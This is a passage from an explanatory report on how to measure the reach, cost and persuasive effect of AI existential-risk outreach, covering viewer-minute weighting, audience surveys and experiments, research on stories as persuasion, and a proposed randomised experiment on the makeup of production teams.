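The formula also gives a person's hundredth minute of viewing the same weight as the first. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long film, even though the film would have more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but was fairly confident he would prefer the film if 5 or 6 million people watched it. This implies that he values an hour about 20 times as much as two minutes, compared with 30 times in the formula. Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes, which would make the hour worth only about six times as much.

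Spartz's advertising income is a rough check on these intuitions, since advertisers pay for influence over an audience. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money per view. But he says a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video. Advertising income is an imperfect measure because advertisers want buyers, and a viewer who would never buy anything might still write to her representative.

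The 80,000 Hours team is even less certain about what viewing is worth. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* suggests that an hour of watching could be worth from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. At $0.11 per hour watched, the *AI 2027* film therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. The team considers even the higher figure reasonable compared with its other programmes. Messinger wrote in January 2026 that the team still had no measure of its final impact, and called this its biggest open question.

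The same difficulty arises with newspapers. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in traditional media, estimates that his organisation gets 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He assumes 57 seconds for a short article and just over two minutes for a long one, and warns that his reader numbers come mostly from circulation figures and may be too high. His estimate falls between those for the two 80,000 Hours films, but Abramovitch plans to give reading a higher weight because it takes more effort than watching.

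Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposes instead counting what viewers do. His main example is a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations that was entirely about emailing politicians with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 25 per thousand views. A film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, led to far fewer emails. If it led to 1,000, its rate would have been about 35 times lower.

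Trazzi replaces the minutes in the formula with the number of successful actions per view and keeps the three weights. He also adds one weight for how neglected a type of video is and another for originality. He thinks someone who has already seen several videos about *AI 2027* will probably learn more from an original story such as *Writing Doom* than from another retelling. This is plausible, but people can disagree about what number to give each extra weight.

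Counting actions works best when a video asks for something people can do immediately. A film that asks for nothing would score zero, even if it led a student to change her degree three years later. Trazzi acknowledges this and recommends comparing channels only with others that serve the same purpose. TikTok clips might introduce people to the subject, explainers might persuade them to act, and technical podcasts might inform people already working on it. A funder who followed this advice could no longer rank all ten channels in one list, but would have a better idea of which kind of video was missing.

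### What to record from the start

Most of these disputes arose because people had to reconstruct costs and audiences years later. A team that wants to avoid them can keep a few records from its first day of work:

- The hours each person spends on research, scripting, filming, editing and promotion, including unpaid hours. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at a different rate of pay, or compare productions that used different mixtures of skills.
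- Cash spending, advertising and revenue as separate amounts, so that a donor and a researcher can each calculate the cost they need.
- Total viewing time from the platform's own statistics after 30 days, 90 days and a year. This lets the team compare a new film with an old one at the same age. It should also separate paid views from unpaid ones, and subscribers from newcomers.
- A forecast of the audience and a set of weights, which the team writes down before release. At least one person outside the team should choose weights independently.
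- A different link for each action the film asks for, and the number of separate people who complete it. One enthusiast who sends 40 emails is not 40 viewers.
- The cost and audience of every video that flopped, and the cost of every script the team abandoned. If a team makes one successful film for $100,000 after dropping two scripts that cost $20,000 each, the success really cost it $140,000.

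## Testing whether audiences understand or change their minds

A team has to ask viewers questions to find out whether they understood a film or believed it, because even complete records of its cost and viewing time don't show this. What the team can learn from the answers depends on when it asks and whom it compares the viewers with.

In a before-and-after survey, people answer the same questions before and after a film or talk. This is cheap and shows whether answers changed, but the film or talk may not have caused the change. Some people give the answer they think the organisers want, and others forget their first answer and pick a slightly different number.

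A randomised experiment can separate a film's effect from other causes of changed opinions by assigning people at random to watch it or something else. Suppose 600 people put the risk of a catastrophic pandemic this century at 15% on average. A randomly chosen half watch a film about pandemics, and their average estimate rises to 24%. The other half watch a film about bridges, and their average rises to 19%, perhaps because the survey questions made them think about pandemics. The pandemic film's effect is therefore about 5 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after survey of only its viewers would have put it at 9.

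In a delayed follow-up, researchers ask the same people the same questions again weeks later to see whether the change lasted. This works best as part of a randomised experiment, because both groups are exposed to the same news in the meantime. The main weakness is that people drop out, and those who found the film dull may drop out first.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how much survey respondents' views changed after a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard. MIRI's June 2026 update mentioned the survey but not the size of the change. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

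Respondents were asked twice how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

The median rose so much more than the mean because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-ranked answer. If exactly 45 people are at 60% or below, and one of them moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by about 0.2 points. So the mean is a better guide to how far the audience moved.

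People who already knew the subject moved less:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row describes only two people, so we can learn very little about experts from it. The other rows form a clearer pattern, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. After hearing an hour of new arguments, people may have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would put some of the people whose views changed most into the top row.

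The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of 50% was ten times that of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, although that survey's question didn't include the assumption about unimpeded companies. People with no interest in the subject might have changed their views more after a similar talk, or they might have left early.

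There was no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure of answering in a room with the author. There was no follow-up either, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. Soares was also one of the two people reporting the results of his own talk. Organisers of a popular talk could get a control group quite easily by drawing lots for the seats and surveying the people who missed out.

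### Articles, videos and headlines

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested how ordinary news coverage affects people's views of extinction risk from AI. *Paper summary: the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, by Georgiadis, describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video and answered again.

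The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of participants also moved AI up their list or added it for the first time, ranging from 26% to 64% across individual surveys. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did, by an average of 4.8 points. But some of the videos featured Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, so the advantage may have come from the speaker rather than the video format.

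The study had no control group and did not measure how long the effect lasted. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half of the average rise persisted, the estimate would settle at around 17%.

In April 2023 the Observatory ran a follow-up with 350 Americans, again 50 for each of seven items. After a video from *The Economist*, 52% of participants ranked AI higher on their list, compared with around 30% for two items from Fox News. Participants also trusted Fox News less. But the items also differed in content, so trust may not explain the gap.

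Two of the items were articles in *Time*, which makes them easier to compare. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down advanced AI development. In the other, Barten and Yampolskiy argued that uncontrollable AI was looking more likely. Yudkowsky's readers raised their estimates of the likelihood of extinction by 11 points on average, and the other article's readers by about 4, but concern rose by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale in both groups. With 50 readers per article, this is only weak evidence that a blunter article can raise people's estimates more without worrying them more.

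The Observatory's surveys also show how quickly opinion can change without an intervention. Before seeing any article or video, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 listed AI among their three most likely causes of extinction. By April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 12.3% did. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a figure of 24% from a later survey of 300 people. A team that surveyed its viewers at the start and end of those months, without a control group, could easily have mistaken the effect of the news for the effect of its own work.

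*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used a much stronger design, with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. It tested a common criticism of existential risk research, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. One group saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ mainly in subject.

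The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

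Concern about one danger doesn't reduce concern about others, at least over the few minutes of a survey. But budgets and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that the experiments don't show whether existential risk crowds out other subjects in funding and regulation.

### Wording, tone and messenger

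In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether words such as "thinks" affect how the public sees AI. They gave Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

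Whether a text used human verbs made little difference to readers' views. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but barely changed their minds about whether AI would replace workers. A text's content seems to matter more than whether it uses human verbs, at least after one reading.

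Adding counterarguments can greatly change how people respond to an argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, who each saw one of eleven arguments for AI risk. In the first round, the arguments came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate of catastrophe while 7 raised it. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the average rose by only about 1.3 points. People changed their answers more often when using a slider than when typing a number, which suggests that some of the changes were noise.

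One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at this. It gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates, and a commenter suggested that people whose guess was higher had moved towards that number. ControlAI's opening list of famous signatories gives no number, so it may avoid this problem.

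The poll is also a reason for caution about *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 short messages about AI, on six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Participants saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that stated a risk did better than those that told a story or appealed to what other people think.

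A forced ranking shows which message people prefer, but if the music argument is right, a message can be compelling without changing anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to talk about everyday harms, so the result suits their case. A campaign can follow that advice by choosing another subject, but a centre can't turn a finding about extinction into one about jobs.

No published experiment appears to have compared calm and alarmed versions of the same existential-risk message. This is surprising, given how long MIRI and its critics have argued about bluntness. The comparison of stories with plain statements of risk comes closest to testing emotional tone.

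There is also little evidence about which presenters persuade audiences. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which AI scientists were among the least trusted scientists, largely because people worried about unintended consequences of their work. An AI researcher may therefore not be a centre's most persuasive presenter, though viewers may come to trust a particular researcher after listening to her.

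*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more direct test with 635 Chinese adults. Each participant viewed a mock social media post for 40 seconds. The post was about a visible or an invisible AI risk and was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, the government, AI companies and AI itself. The description gives no results. With only about 53 people for each of the twelve combinations of risk type and source, the experiment could miss modest differences between messengers.

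### What a story adds

Many centres hire creative people to tell stories. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story moved people's beliefs in the intended direction by about 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to ahead of about 62% of the others. Effects were about as large after a delay as they were immediately. They were smaller in the field than in laboratories and online.

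Stories therefore work better than no message, but a centre usually wants to know whether they work better than a clear explanation. Only 14 of the 77 experiments compared a story with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information, and they showed no significant difference. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories may help mainly because more people choose to watch them. For example, if a story and a lecture each move a viewer by 3 points, but three times as many people watch the story, the story has three times the total effect.

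Other reviews report more favorable results for stories. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that measured effects both immediately and later. At both points, stories had a larger effect than other messages on attitudes and intentions, but not on beliefs. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories about the environment made people see more risk, especially in videos. That subject is closer to the work of an existential risk centre, although no one has witnessed human extinction the way people have witnessed floods.

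Stories have a clearer advantage in helping people understand. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of more than 75 samples and over 33,000 participants, found that people understood and remembered stories better than essays. A viewer may therefore remember the plot of *AI 2027*, and the year in its title, long after she would have forgotten a report on the same forecasts.

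None of this research compares a full-length story with an equally careful explanation of the same existential risk. It also compares types of message rather than levels of skill, even though a good scriptwriter can improve a lecture and a researcher can write a terrible story.

### Understanding without agreeing

Most of these studies measured persuasion, several of them loosely. In a pilot study by Wilson, 79% of people reported being more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. They were judging their own change of mind, and anyone who wanted to be agreeable knew which answer to give. A commenter on Georgiadis's study objected instead that outreach shouldn't measure its success by how many people it frightens.

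Testing whether viewers understood a film requires different questions from testing what they believe. Suppose a film explains that a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for AGI but sees a 75% chance that it will come later. Asking viewers what the forecaster thinks tests comprehension, while asking what they think themselves tests belief. Viewers can answer the first question correctly even if they think the forecast is nonsense. They can also be persuaded of something the film didn't say, such as that AGI will arrive in 2027.

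Questions that test understanding have to be about what the source claims, because experts disagree about what is true. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI at all. A test that marked either opinion as correct would measure agreement with whoever wrote the test.

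AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but people often think they understand something when they don't. Hou and colleagues gave readers a nine-question comprehension test and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. That makes sense for a study of opinions, but the failure rates also suggest how well people understood each text. About 12.5% of readers failed after the human-sounding text on language models, compared with 19% after the plainer one. The gap could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, words like "think" helped people follow the text without changing their opinions. MIRI's tests of which metaphor people understand best are closer to what a communications team needs.

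### An experiment on the team

No published experiment appears to have varied the makeup of the team that produced a message about existential risk. Such an experiment would be expensive but not especially complicated.

The organisers could start with 24 findings on subjects such as AI, volcanoes and nuclear winter, after removing any that could help somebody do harm. Independent specialists would write a full statement of each finding and a set of comprehension questions. The organisers would then recruit 72 researchers and 72 communicators and randomly assign them to 36 teams of four, with twelve teams of only researchers, twelve of only communicators, and twelve with two of each. Because the assignment is random, the mixed teams shouldn't systematically have more talented members.

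Each team would make two short films, and each finding would go at random to one team of each kind. Every film would have the same budget, and everyone would get the same daily pay. Communicator-only teams could read anything published but couldn't consult the scientist behind the finding, because that would effectively make them mixed teams.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Specialists who don't know which team made a film compare it with the full statement and count errors and missing conditions |
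| Watch time | One group of viewers chooses from a menu of films and can stop at any time |
| Comprehension | Another group, assigned to films at random, watches to the end and answers the questions immediately and a month later |
| Belief | The same group estimates the risk a month later, as does a control group that watched an unrelated film |

The two groups of viewers are necessary because people who choose to watch a film differ from those who don't. If a lively film attracts people who know nothing about the subject, its viewers may score worse than the few enthusiasts who watched a dull one.

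The belief score should measure how far people's beliefs moved towards what the finding supports, so a higher estimate of risk shouldn't automatically count as success. A good film about Toby Ord's upper limit on the natural rate of extinction, for example, might make viewers less worried about volcanoes.

It would be simpler to give one finding to three teams and show each film to 100,000 people. But that would only reveal which of three films was best. One team might have an unusually gifted presenter, or the finding might happen to suit animation. More viewers can't fix this, as a rough formula for the uncertainty in the difference between two kinds of team shows:

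> Standard error = √[2 × (T² ÷ teams + F² ÷ films + V² ÷ viewers)]

T, F and V are the standard deviations between teams of the same kind, between films by the same team, and between viewers of the same film. The numbers of teams, films and viewers are for each kind of team. Suppose T is 8, F is 6 and V is 20 on a 100-point comprehension test. These are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

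| Teams of each kind | Films | Viewers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 14.1 points |
| 12 | 24 | 2,400 | 3.7 points |
| 12 | 24 | 24,000 | 3.7 points |
| 24 | 48 | 4,800 | 2.6 points |

With twelve teams of each kind, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 or 11 points. With 24 of each, it could detect a difference of about 7 points. At $10,000 a film, the 72 films in the smaller version would cost $720,000, while paying 7,200 people $5 each to watch one would cost $36,000. A funder with extra money should spend it on more teams and findings, because ten times as many viewers would barely help the experiment detect smaller differences.

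New teams might also do worse than established ones. MIRI's new writers and senior staff spent much of 2024 discovering how differently they pictured their readers, and a mixed team with a few weeks to make two films could spend most of that time doing the same. The organisers could reduce this problem by having every team make an unscored practice film first.
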